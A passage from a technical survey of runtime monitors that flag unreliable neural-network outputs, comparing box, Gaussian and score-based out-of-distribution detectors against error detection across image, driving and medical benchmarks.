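Tight boxes also make safety proofs easier. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a second group that arrived at box monitors at about the same time while trying to verify networks for driving. Proving that no camera image can lead to an unsafe output is usually too hard. It is easier to prove that no activations inside a box can do so, and have a monitor check during operation that the activations stay in the box. Enlarging the box reduces false alarms, but the proof then has to cover more activations and may fail.

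### Measuring how tight the boxes are

Henzinger and colleagues chose one τ for all classes and layers of a network. To see what this setting does, Wu and colleagues divide the single large box into a grid and count the cells that the cluster boxes touch. For the five images above, each neuron's range has five intervals, which gives 25 cells. One cluster box touches four cells and the other touches three, so the "clustering coverage" is 7/25 = 0.28. Clustering removed the empty space that made up most of the large box. Exact counts are impractical with many neurons, but upper and lower estimates differed by less than 0.1% in Wu and colleagues' MNIST tests.

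The monitor also has a second set of boxes, built from the training images that the network got wrong. It accepts an input whose activations lie only in a box of correct answers. If the activations lie in boxes of both kinds, it reports "uncertainty", and otherwise it rejects the input. Frequent overlap means either that the boxes are too coarse or that the network does not separate right answers from wrong ones. Treating "uncertainty" as rejection will discard more correct answers, while the extra boxes bring no benefit if it is treated as acceptance.

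Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for an MNIST classifier, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve values of τ. They tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 clothing pictures. At most settings, the monitors rarely rejected a correctly classified digit but accepted many clothing pictures. Reducing τ made them reject more of the clothing, and in most classes it did not affect the results for digits until τ fell below about 0.1. For four of the ten classes, reducing τ made no difference.

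Very small clusters, however, can make the monitor overfit. If a cluster contains only one training image, its box accepts only activations identical to that image's. The best layer to monitor was the output layer for digits, but usually the fourth from last when Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a clothing classifier. They found no general rule for choosing the layer.

### Gaussian ranges

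A box has to contain every recorded value, so one unusual training image can stretch it. Gaussian monitors avoid this by computing the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's values and accepting the range that should hold about 95% of them. With many neurons, at least one is likely to fall outside its range even for an ordinary image. If 40 neurons varied independently, all of them would be in range for only 13% of ordinary images. The monitor therefore counts the neurons in range and raises an alarm if there are too few.

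Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, combined the two ideas by clustering the recorded values, as for boxes, and then fitting Gaussian ranges within each cluster. They set the alarm threshold so that the monitor accepts 90% of the familiar images that the network classifies correctly. The table gives the share of the network's errors that the monitors caught at this setting, with one set of ranges per class and with three clusters.

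| Images that the network got wrong | CIFAR-10, no clusters | CIFAR-10, three clusters | GTSRB, no clusters | GTSRB, three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 5.2% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 49.9% |
| Added Gaussian noise | 3.4% | 19.5% | 27.9% | 44.5% |
| Blur | 2.5% | 17.0% | 20.8% | 38.7% |
| Changed lighting | 9.1% | 24.6% | 46.3% | 65.5% |
| Changed contrast | 12.0% | 32.4% | 87.9% | 97.3% |

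Rejecting a tenth of all images at random would catch about a tenth of the errors. On CIFAR-10, the monitor without clusters did worse than that in four of the five rows. Clustering raised the share of errors caught to between 1.7 and 3.2 times the random level, which still leaves most errors undetected. Traffic signs look much more alike within a class, and the monitors did far better on them.

Clustering can make a Gaussian monitor catch fewer errors. Hashemi and colleagues tested a multivariate Gaussian, which already describes how neurons vary together. It caught 24.2% of the errors on familiar CIFAR-10 images without clusters and 16.2% with three.

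They aimed to catch errors rather than unfamiliar images, so they left out of the test any altered images that the network still classified correctly. This is a fair way to measure detection, but it excludes the cases in which a monitor undermines generalisation by rejecting unfamiliar images that the network classifies correctly. The false-rejection rate of 10% applies only to familiar images. If changed lighting pushes the activations of wrongly classified signs out of range, it may do the same to correctly classified ones, and the false-rejection rate for those could be much higher.

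The choice of a Gaussian curve also affects coarseness. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan call the assumption arbitrary and suggest Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. To guarantee covering 95% of values, a range based on Chebyshev's inequality has to extend about 4.5 standard deviations on each side of the mean, compared with about 2 for a Gaussian. The wider range accepts more harmless variation and more novelty.

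### False alarms on a race track

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) moved these monitors from image benchmarks to a laboratory race track, where a network produced waypoints for a vehicle from camera images. The training data was good enough for the network to do this, but the monitor raised many false alarms when nothing unusual was happening. Cheng attributes them to random variation in how the images were collected, such as slight changes in the light during the day. Enlarging the region with a validation set did not solve the problem, because the validation images were also only a finite sample of the possible conditions.

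Cheng considers a false-alarm rate of 1% unacceptable for driving. At ten camera images per second, that rate would produce one false alarm every ten seconds on average.

The solution is to replace each training image's recorded values with worst-case bounds. Developers choose a limit Δ and calculate the lowest and highest values each monitored neuron could take if every input value changed by up to Δ. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b from two inputs and a training image has a = 0.5 and b = 0.4. An ordinary monitor records 0.6. With Δ = 0.1, the lowest possible value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9, so the monitor records the range from 0.3 to 0.9. In a deep network, each layer's ranges become the inputs for the next layer's calculation, up to the monitored layer.

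This widens the region where the network is sensitive to small changes and leaves it narrow elsewhere. For example, a neuron that computes 0.1a + 0.1b would get a range of only 0.07 to 0.11. A box monitor takes the lowest and highest bounds over all training images. For on/off patterns, a neuron whose bounds lie on both sides of the switching point becomes a "don't care". Cheng also describes an intermediate version that uses two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals its value falls in.

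The monitor is guaranteed not to raise an alarm if the current input differs from some training input by at most Δ in every value. Developers can set this limit on the activations of an earlier layer instead of on pixels.

The guarantee leaves out a good deal:

- It does not cover inputs further than Δ from every training image. Fog will often exceed a small Δ, and so can a slight turn of the camera, because it moves edges to different pixels. The monitor may still reject correct answers on such images.
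- It does not concern whether the answer is right. If a tiny change to a training image makes the network fail, the monitor is certain to accept the error.
- Acceptance does not prove that an input is close to the training data. The bounds take the worst case for each neuron separately, so the region also includes combinations of values that no nearby image could produce.

On the track, the best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images within the operating conditions. The robust version reduced this to 0.125%. At ten images per second, the average time between false alarms would rise from 16 to 80 seconds, which is still short for a vehicle whose fallback is braking. Cheng tested detection with scenes missing from the training data, including darkness, a construction site and ice on the track. He reports that the detection rate stayed roughly the same, but gives no figures.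 Some other monitors had no false alarms, but they hardly ever warned of anything.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

The early monitors gave only a yes or a no, so changing their coarseness meant rebuilding or enlarging the region. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) replaced the yes or no with a graded score that either counts the values outside the closest box or adds up how far outside they are. In the two-neuron example, both (0.21, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.7) have one value outside the closest box, but the distances are 0.01 and 0.4 respectively. Developers can then choose how much deviation to accept by moving a single threshold.

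Yahiaoui and colleagues also monitor convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. They record each filter's lowest and highest response and the share of positions where it is active. Recording every position separately would make the monitor react whenever an object moved within the frame. These summaries make the monitor tolerate some harmless changes even before anyone sets a threshold.

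On the OpenOOD benchmark, their basic score had an AUROC of 94.5% for a CIFAR-10 classifier when the unknown images looked very different from the training data, and 90.7% when they looked similar. For ImageNet-1K, a version that weights the score by the network's class probabilities reached 95.1% and 78.6%, respectively. It was the best of the distance-based methods they compared, but SCALE, which rescales the network's activations, did better on ImageNet-1K, with 96.5% and 81.4%.

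In their tests of different settings, adding earlier layers to the CIFAR-100 monitor raised AUROC on very different images from 83.5% to as much as 90.0%, but lowered it on similar-looking unknown classes from 79.6% to 76.2% with the most layers. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, so a monitor that includes them becomes more sensitive to how an image looks and, in this case, less able to recognise a new class. If the network copes well with fog or noise, such a monitor may reject images that the network would classify correctly. The scores do not measure this possible loss, because the benchmark images were all of unknown classes.

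More clusters improved detection on CIFAR-10, but slightly worsened it for similar-looking classes on CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute the decline to noisy estimates of the lowest and highest values in small clusters, the same problem Wu and colleagues noticed with digits.

Researchers have also applied box monitors beyond image classifiers. *BAM* (2024) extended them to object detectors without changing or retraining the detector, and Dario and colleagues use a monitor of this type on runway images. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) applies boxes to language models fine-tuned for a specialist subject, to filter out questions beyond the model's competence. It enlarges each side of a box in proportion to the spread of the recorded values until 95% of known questions pass. It also adjusts the fine-tuning so that the monitor accepts paraphrases, which are worded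 differently but have the same answer. The developers thus specify one kind of novelty that should pass.

Some recent monitors for object detectors learn from labelled failures instead of enclosing normal activations. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors a detector that locates road users in laser scans. For each scan, it summarises the activations of each channel with five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum. A small second network receives the summaries of four successive scans and estimates whether the detector has just missed an object in the corridor ahead of the car. This second network was trained on 22,507 labelled scans from the NuScenes driving dataset, without changing the detector.

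In the test set, the detector missed at least one object in 918 of 6,019 scans. The monitor's AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used one scan at a time. The false-alarm rates show what this means in use:

| Scans with a missed object that the monitor flags | Scans without a missed object that it flags | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 2.7 |
| 80% | 50.2% | 3.5 |
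| 90% | 64.2% | 4.0 |
| 95% | 75.9% | 4.4 |

Flagging scans at random would give 5.6 false alarms per correct one. A car that braked at every alarm could hardly drive at any of these settings. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a supervisory signal that needs little computation, rather than a safety mechanism on its own. The test scans came from the same dataset as the training scans, so an unusual change in conditions did not cause the false alarms.

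Yatbaz and colleagues also tested a monitor closer to the older idea. It measured how far a scan's statistics lay from those of training scans without a missed object, and its AUROC was 0.617. A monitor that used the same statistics from a single scan, but learned from the labelled failures, did better, with an AUROC of 0.679.

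## Rejecting unfamiliar inputs or rejecting wrong answers

Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor did better when it learned from labelled failures than when it measured the distance from normal scans. Most developers have no set of labelled failures to train on, but when they tune and compare monitors they face a similar choice between scoring them on finding unfamiliar inputs and scoring them on finding wrong answers. Much of the generalisation that a system loses through monitoring is lost because developers chose a monitor for finding unfamiliar inputs when the system needed one that finds wrong answers.

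Guérin and colleagues, who defined the model scope, argue that OOD detection is only a proxy for error detection. It assumes that a network will be right on inputs similar to its training data and wrong on others. The two tasks don't need different kinds of monitor, since developers build monitors for both from the training data and can use the same score for either. The tasks differ in how monitors are tested, and therefore in which monitor performs best.

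### Where the training distribution ends

To test a monitor on OOD detection, evaluators first have to decide which images are OOD. Guérin and colleagues illustrate why this is difficult by running ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 test images at increasing brightness. The first two columns below give their figures. The others show what would happen if a monitor rejected all 10,000 images at each brightness level.

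| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Errors caught | Correct answers discarded | Correct answers discarded per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.937 | 630 | 9,370 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 0.804 | 1,960 | 8,040 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 4,480 | 5,520 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 6,210 | 3,790 | 0.6 |

Accuracy falls step by step, with no natural point at which the images become OOD. At factor 2 the network has lost 13 percentage points but still classifies four in five images correctly. Whether to reject a whole level depends on how much worse a missed error is than a discarded correct answer. If a missed error is three times as bad, rejecting every image does less harm than accepting every image at factor 3, but not at factor 2.

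Other ways of separating in-distribution from OOD images also have problems. Guérin and colleagues cite a mathematical result that new images almost never lie between the training images, because the space of possible images has so many dimensions. In this sense, even ordinary test images are outside the distribution, and only the training images are unambiguously inside it. Asking people to mark the OOD images doesn't solve the problem either, since images that people find difficult are not necessarily difficult for the network. New classes are easier to define, because a picture of a dinosaur, for example, clearly belongs to none of the ten classes of CIFAR-10. But a corrupted image may also no longer fit its label. One of the dogs in the brightness example is so washed out at factor 4 that Guérin and colleagues ask whether it is still a dog.

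They do offer one unambiguous definition, that a set of images is OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition depends on the network and applies only to sets. It could help an operator notice that performance is declining over time, but a runtime monitor has to judge each image separately.

### What a perfect OOD detector would do

Suppose evaluators agreed on which inputs count as OOD and someone built a detector that always identified them correctly. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector, which is easy in an experiment because evaluators know which collection each image came from. They took networks that other researchers had already trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) or SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They paired each collection with nine OOD sets. Three contained new classes, three contained covariate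 shifts (brightness at factor 3, blur and coarse pixels), and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to make a network fail. This gave 27 datasets, or 54 combinations across two network architectures, ResNet and DenseNet.

They then measured how well the perfect OOD detector detects errors, using recall and precision. Recall is the share of the network's errors that the monitor rejects. Precision is the share of rejected answers that were wrong, so a precision of 0.6 means that four in ten rejections discard a correct answer.

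With new classes, precision was always 1, because the network cannot correctly label an image from a class it was not trained on. Median recall was still below 0.93, so in a typical case a perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. Under covariate shifts and attacks, it missed a larger share of the errors and its precision was markedly lower.

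On a test set of 10,000 unchanged CIFAR-10 images and the same 10,000 at brightness factor 3, a perfect OOD detector rejects all the bright images, catching 4,480 errors and discarding 5,520 correct answers. It accepts all the unchanged images, including 630 errors. Its recall for errors is therefore 0.88 and its precision 0.45, although its AUROC for OOD detection is 100%. If 10,000 images of new classes replaced the bright ones, every rejected answer would be wrong, so recall would be 0.94 and precision 1.

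A developer who uses OOD detection as a proxy for error detection could choose the wrong monitor, because monitors can rank differently on the two tasks. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors over the 54 combinations, giving each score the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall. The six were a box monitor, a feature-distance score, two scores based on the network's output, and versions of those two with a correction called ReAct. The box monitor clearly rejected the largest share of the network's errors, but it did not stand out in this way at finding OOD images. ReAct's benefit was easiest to see in error detection.

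The choice of target also affects how developers should build a monitor. Including every training image in the region that counts as normal makes sense for OOD detection, but not for error detection, because the network misclassifies some of those images. One ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. That is only about 0.25%, but a few outliers can greatly enlarge a box.

Cheng et al. and Henzinger et al. had built their monitors only from correctly classified images. Guérin et al. tested whether this helps, using a simple box monitor without clusters. Leaving out the misclassified images raised average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, a small but consistent gain across the 54 combinations (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹). Average precision was 0.68 with or without those images, though it was slightly worse without them in a paired test.

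They conclude that the monitor detects more errors without discarding additional correct answers, but this does not quite follow. If precision stays at 0.68 while the monitor catches more errors, it must also reject proportionally more correct answers. The smaller boxes make the monitor reject more of both, still in a ratio of about one correct answer to two errors.

Later researchers have largely accepted the argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* adopts error detection as the monitor's task because doing so avoids the ambiguous definition of OOD. Dario and colleagues, who monitor runway detectors, call OOD detection at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

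### What the common scores measure

Most post-hoc monitors give each image a single score and reject the image if its score is on the wrong side of a threshold. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) divides these scores into four groups, according to whether they use the network's output, altered activations or weights, distances between features, or features and output together.

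The oldest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is simply the share that softmax gives to the winning class. It depends only on the differences between the network's raw class scores, called logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves it unchanged. The energy score, in contrast, responds to their overall level. With the sign chosen so that a high value means a familiar image, it is

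E(x) = log( exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K) ),

where z₁ to z_K are the logits for the K classes. It usually comes close to the largest logit, which some detectors use directly under the name Max-Logit. Three invented images show how the scores can disagree:

| Image | Logits for car, truck, pedestrian | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear car | 10, 2, 1 | 99.95% | 10.0 |
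| Car in fog | 5, −3, −4 | 99.95% | 5.0 |
| Car or truck, hard to tell | 10, 10, 1 | 50% | 10.7 |

Fog has lowered all the logits of the second image by the same amount, so the car logit is still the highest by the same margin. An energy threshold of 8 would reject this correct answer and accept the third image, for which the prediction is no better than a guess. A softmax threshold of 90% would accept the second image and reject the third. Energy is the better score if low logits indicate an object of an unknown class, but softmax is better if they indicate fog.

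Feature-distance scores use the activations of the layer before the output, which researchers call features. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features h(x) lie from the nearest class average:

s(x) = − min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in training, and Σ describes how the features vary within classes. Dividing by Σ gives deviations less weight in directions where familiar images vary a lot. The nearest-neighbour score, KNN, instead uses the distance to the k-th closest training image. Neither score measures how close the network was to choosing another class.

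ReAct and ASH alter activations. ReAct caps unusually high activations before computing a score such as energy. ViM combines evidence from the logits and the feature vector. It adds to the logits a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which the training data mainly varies.

### Real scores on new classes and changed images

Older test sets could not show which kind of shift these scores detect, because images of new classes also tended to look different. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues built a test set that changes the classes but hardly anything else. Its 31,807 images of 637 classes come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes were drawn from, so they went through the same collection process as the familiar images. They removed classes that contain a known class or belong to one, such as "frozen dessert", which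 includes the known class "ice cream". They also removed classes that people cannot reliably tell from a known one, such as violas, which can be mistaken for violins.

In one demonstration, Yang and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 classifier a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier recognised it with almost 100% confidence, and softmax, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images. They then zoomed in on the ostrich. The classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, and softmax still ranked it above 95.3% of the new-class images, but energy ranked it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. If each method's threshold were set to reject three quarters of the new-class images, ViM and ReAct would discard this correct answer.

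The ostrich is only one image, but larger tests had similar results. Yang and colleagues compared images of new classes with ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of known classes. They used a separate network to measure each image's distance from its closest ImageNet-1K image. At equal distance, energy, ViM and ReAct detected the renditions more readily than the new classes. The difference was not statistically significant for the softmax score.

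They also ran detectors on untrained networks with random weights. Nothing can be in-distribution for a network that has seen no data, so a sound detector should perform no better than chance. The detectors stayed near chance on the new-class images, but they consistently flagged blurred images as unfamiliar and rated noisy ones as more familiar than ordinary photographs. Some of their sensitivity to image quality must therefore come from the network's structure and the scoring formula rather than from training.

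The main experiment tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent. In the first two columns, a detector should accept every image of a known class and reject every image of a new class. In the last two, it should accept only correctly classified images and reject both misclassified images and images of new classes.

| Detector | New classes, among ordinary photographs | New classes, among renditions | Errors, ordinary photographs and new classes | Errors, renditions and new classes |
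|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8 | 48.0 | 86.9 | 76.1 |
| Max-Logit | 80.5 | 40.4 | 84.1 | 68.9 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 38.9 | 83.1 | 66.4 |
| Max-Cosine | 80.7 | 36.3 | 84.8 | 71.5 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 35.9 | 82.5 | 67.1 |
| ASH-B | 79.5 | 46.2 | 81.0 | 71.7 |
| ReAct | 63.4 | 35.0 | 65.7 | 47.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 37.8 | 65.9 | 58.4 |
| KNN | 59.3 | 36.9 | 55.0 | 52.7 |

No detector beat the softmax score by as much as one point at finding new classes among ordinary photographs. On OpenImage-O, an older test set from a different source, ASH-B had beaten it by 5.5 points and ViM by 4.3. Yang and colleagues attribute these larger leads to hidden covariate shift in the older set. When they examined individual images, they found that ViM tended to flag images that looked like textures and ASH-B tended to flag images that contained text.

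Every figure in the second column is below 50%, so the detectors rated renditions of known classes as more suspicious than images of unknown ones. The softmax score detected errors best in both of the last columns, and also on corrupted images and sketches. ReAct had helped in Guérin and colleagues' tests on small images but ranked near the bottom here, so its value evidently varies with the data and the network.

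Yang and colleagues also set the thresholds of seven of the detectors so that each rejected 75% of the new-class images. The table shows what share of the network's correct answers each detector then rejected.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Max-Logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
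| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
| KNN | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

ViM and the softmax score had the same AUROC, 79.8%, for detecting new classes among ordinary photographs. But if each had to catch three quarters of the images from new classes, ViM would discard 85% of the correct answers on corrupted images and the softmax score 54%. Choosing the softmax score would therefore preserve more of the network's generalisation, but more than half of these correct answers would still be lost, because they often get scores as low as those of new classes.

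The softmax score's advantage at error detection comes from images of known classes that the network gets wrong. Yang and colleagues broke the results down into pairs of groups, giving the probability that a detector scores an image from the first group as more familiar than one from the second:

| Detector | Correct answers over new classes | Wrong answers on familiar images over new classes | Correct answers over wrong answers on familiar images |
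|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.9% | 54.7% | 86.4% |
| Max-Logit | 86.3% | 61.8% | 77.7% |
| Energy | 85.4% | 62.4% | 76.2% |

The AUROC for new classes is the average of the first two columns, weighted by the network's accuracy. For a network that is right on 76% of familiar images, the softmax score gets 0.76 × 86.9 + 0.24 × 54.7 = 79.2, and Max-Logit gets 80.4. Max-Logit is slightly worse in the first column, so its lead comes entirely from the second. It rates misclassified familiar images as more familiar than the softmax score does, which makes it a better OOD detector but a worse monitor. This can happen because two high logits, as in the earlier coin-toss image, give a high energy score but a low softmax score.

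### Which changed images a system should accept

Some researchers do not accept error detection as the target, and they disagree with it from opposite sides.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* holds that a detector should accept all images with a covariate shift and reject only new classes, because the purpose of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training data. In one of its benchmarks, a network learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one image bank, and the detector should accept chest X-rays from other hospitals but reject bone X-rays and CT scans. The softmax score had an average AUROC of 21.7% on this task, so it usually assigned more confidence to a scan it should have rejected than to a chest X-ray it should have accepted.

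The paper's own score, SEM, tries to remove the effect of style. It estimates how likely the features near the output are, which reflect both content and style, and how likely the simple statistics of the first layer are, which reflect mostly style. Dividing the first likelihood by the second should leave only content:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(x_n),

where x stands for the features near the output and x_n for the style statistics. The division is valid only if content and style vary independently, which is an assumption. SEM reached 97.2% on the X-ray task. It also separated handwritten digits from letters well when the detector had to accept digits in other styles, with an AUROC of 96.7% against 32.5% for softmax. For photographs of objects, its lead over softmax on similar-looking new classes was only about four points, 75.7% against 71.6%. The best version of SEM also involves fine-tuning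 the network, so it is not a purely post-hoc monitor.

These results show that detectors need not react to style as strongly as the common ones do. But the benchmark has the same weakness as OpenOOD v1.5. To get a perfect score in full-spectrum detection, a monitor must accept even the shifted images that the network misclassifies, such as an X-ray from another hospital in which it misses an infection. Error detection avoids this problem, as Yang and colleagues note, because it does not penalise a monitor for rejecting shifted images on which the network is wrong.

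The opposite objection comes from medicine. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* argues that some covariate shifts hide, distort or remove the evidence a network needs, so that the image no longer supports its label even though the label is still valid. A correct answer is then a coincidence, and the monitor should discard it too. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* takes a similar view in its rival definition of model scope, which counts an input as in scope if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features on which its output relies. If those features are missing, the system should discard the prediction, however plausible the image and the output look.

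This objection identifies a real weakness in scoring by right and wrong answers. If ink covers the mole in 100 skin photographs and the network effectively guesses at random between "benign" and "malignant", it will be right on about 50 of them. An error-detection test would then count about 50 false rejections against a monitor that rejects all 100, although nothing in the images separates the correct guesses from the incorrect ones. In practice, the two views would often lead to the same decision. Rejecting all 100 images discards about one correct answer for every error caught, which is worthwhile whenever a missed error does more harm than a needless rejection.

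Such shifts are hard to tell from harmless ones, and the paper concedes that the two form a continuum without an agreed boundary. Its experiments included photographs of skin lesions with ink marks or colour charts in view. Purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points and black ink by about 9. These losses are serious in a clinic, but a 9-point drop means that black ink caused a net loss of about nine correct answers per hundred images. To get a perfect score on the benchmark, a monitor must reject every image with ink, including those the classifier still got right for good reasons.

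The same experiments give another reason not to rely on unfamiliarity. Across 40 detection methods and 3,795 settings, most methods detected a foreign object better if its colour was similar to that of the image region the network had learned to use. For a lesion classifier, the Mahalanobis score detected red ink much better than black ink, with an AUROC 31.5% higher. When the colour was dissimilar, average AUROC fell by 7.1 percentage points for feature-based methods and by 1.5 for methods based on the network's confidence. This is probably because colour varies widely in the training data, and the Mahalanobis score gives little weight to directions with high variance. How well the score detected each colour of ink was only weakly related to how much the ink lowered accuracy, with a correlation of 0.39. A monitor that uses this score may therefore reject correct answers on images with harmless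 red ink and accept wrong answers caused by black ink.

Li and colleagues argue that the common methods are unsuited even to detecting OOD inputs. Feature-based methods measure how far an image's features are from those seen in training, and output-based methods measure how unsure the network is about which known label to assign. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, whose features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

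To estimate how much of the problem better scores could solve, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images. Real detectors cannot be trained this way, because nobody has examples of every future OOD input. No feature-based score is likely to remove the errors that this classifier still makes. Adding information about which directions in the features were useful raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one kind of OOD image made detection worse for others, so developers cannot choose them in advance.

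Output-based scores typically fail on ordinary photographs that show several objects. More than one label fits such a photograph, so the network's uncertainty is high even though the image is familiar. These scores separated such photographs from new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Ensembles, which compare the outputs of several networks, do not solve the problem, because their disagreement also reflects uncertainty about which known label fits. In theory, this disagreement would shrink with more training data, even though new classes would remain just as possible.

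This criticism matters less for error detection. Although uncertainty about the label is a poor sign that an image is OOD, it is a reasonable sign that the answer is wrong. This helps to explain why the softmax score does well in Yang and colleagues' error tests. A monitor meant to catch errors should flag a photograph when the network gives two objects similar probabilities. Neither kind of score can reliably catch confident errors, such as a dog that the network confidently labels a cat.

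Li and colleagues also think developers have to choose deliberately between generalising to unfamiliar inputs and detecting them. Engineers design networks to give the same output when an object moves within the picture or the lighting changes, so using that output to detect such changes works against the design. For noisy images or scans from another hospital, they would often rather have a network that handles the change than a monitor that raises an alarm. They add that outlier training can make a network worse at handling such inputs.

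### Newer detectors and larger pretrained networks

The 2023 experiments used networks that are small by today's standards. Many developers instead start from a foundation model, a large network that others have pretrained on a vast image collection. Its richer features might separate new classes from known ones better, and so make it less important whether a monitor targets unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers.

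Some evidence supports this. Much of the older evidence predates *ImageNet-OOD*'s strictest comparisons, but *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several pretrained models without further training. DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images, did best by a large margin with a nearest-neighbour score. However, the OOD images included the iNaturalist, SUN and Textures sets, which Yang and colleagues criticise for coming from narrow domains. A detector can do well on these sets by picking up differences in how the pictures look. Li and colleagues tested the largest DINOv2 model on ImageNet-OOD. Even their classifier trained on both in-distribution and OOD examples had an error of more than 5%, and the best real detector did worse.

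Pretraining also helps less when the task is far from the pretraining data. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested detectors based on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, on industrial pictures of almonds. These detectors generally did worse than specialised OOD detectors, and CLIP was also poor at classifying the familiar images.

Rozumnyi and colleagues designed a harder test for detecting new classes. They searched the ImageNet-1K validation set for images that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, and annotators confirmed 655 of them. One, labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. Because these images come from the same collection as the familiar ones, a detector cannot succeed by relying on a difference in source. They tried 21 post-hoc scores on eight classifiers, from ResNet-50 to the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images,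 ResNet-50 with its best score accepted 80.2% of the new-class images, and DINOv3 with its best score accepted 64.4%. When they added models that match images to text, no combination accepted fewer than 51%.

The ranking of the scores has changed, though. Variants of the Mahalanobis score were the best for six of the eight classifiers, whereas the original version came near the bottom in Yang and colleagues' tests. The variants beat the next-best score by only 2.1 points for ResNet-50 and 2.8 for DINOv3. Better features have thus made feature distances competitive for finding new classes, but the task is still not easy.

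Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report that feature-based OOD scores used alone still detect errors less well than the softmax score, and that no other output-based score consistently beats it. But they also found information that the softmax score misses. In a network with 768 features, a small change noticeably affects the softmax score in only one direction, and the other 767 directions may contain signs of an error.

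Most feature distances add little, because they mainly measure how well the classes are separated, which the softmax score already reflects. Measuring distance from the predicted class instead of from all training images improved a feature score by 5.6 percentage points when Shin and Kim used it alone. Once they combined it with softmax, the improvement shrank to about 0.2 points. Their method, CANARY, therefore works on what is left after removing the main directions of variation:

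1. It subtracts the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, leaving a residual.
2. It measures the distance from this residual to the 100th-nearest residual among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. It converts the distance and the softmax score to percentiles on correctly classified validation images.
4. It combines the two with a single weight, chosen on ordinary validation images.

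Shin and Kim tested this on 385 combinations of network and shifted test set, using five networks. On a measure based on the risk-coverage curve, CANARY matched or improved on the softmax score in 382 combinations, and its losses in the other three were within random variation. The gains were largest on natural shifts, such as renditions and objects photographed from odd angles, and smallest where softmax already worked well. For two versions of the same network, the gains were 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUROC. Distance from the predicted class mattered here despite its small average contribution. On one set of difficult natural photographs, distance from the training data as a whole helped less, and it made the result worse for one network.

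The 2023 findings therefore still support the softmax score as a baseline, but not the stronger claim that features add nothing. Features can help if developers use them to find answers that are unusual for the predicted class, and tune the result on errors. However, Shin and Kim's shifted images all belong to known classes, so their results do not show whether CANARY would catch the dog.

A more direct approach is to learn from failures, as Yatbaz and colleagues did. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a foundation model in this way to predict when an object detector will miss something critical to safety. The method labels images as safe or unsafe according to how the detector performed on them, so the monitor can learn that some unfamiliar images are harmless. However, the monitor may miss kinds of failure that its developers did not collect.

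## Training a network to flag unknown inputs, and its accuracy under changed conditions

Outlier training teaches a network to be uncertain about images of unknown things, called outliers. It is meant to catch the confident errors that post-hoc scores miss, such as labelling a dog as a cat, but it can make the network worse at recognising known objects in fog or noise.

### Penalising confidence on outliers

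Outlier training minimises a sum of two terms:

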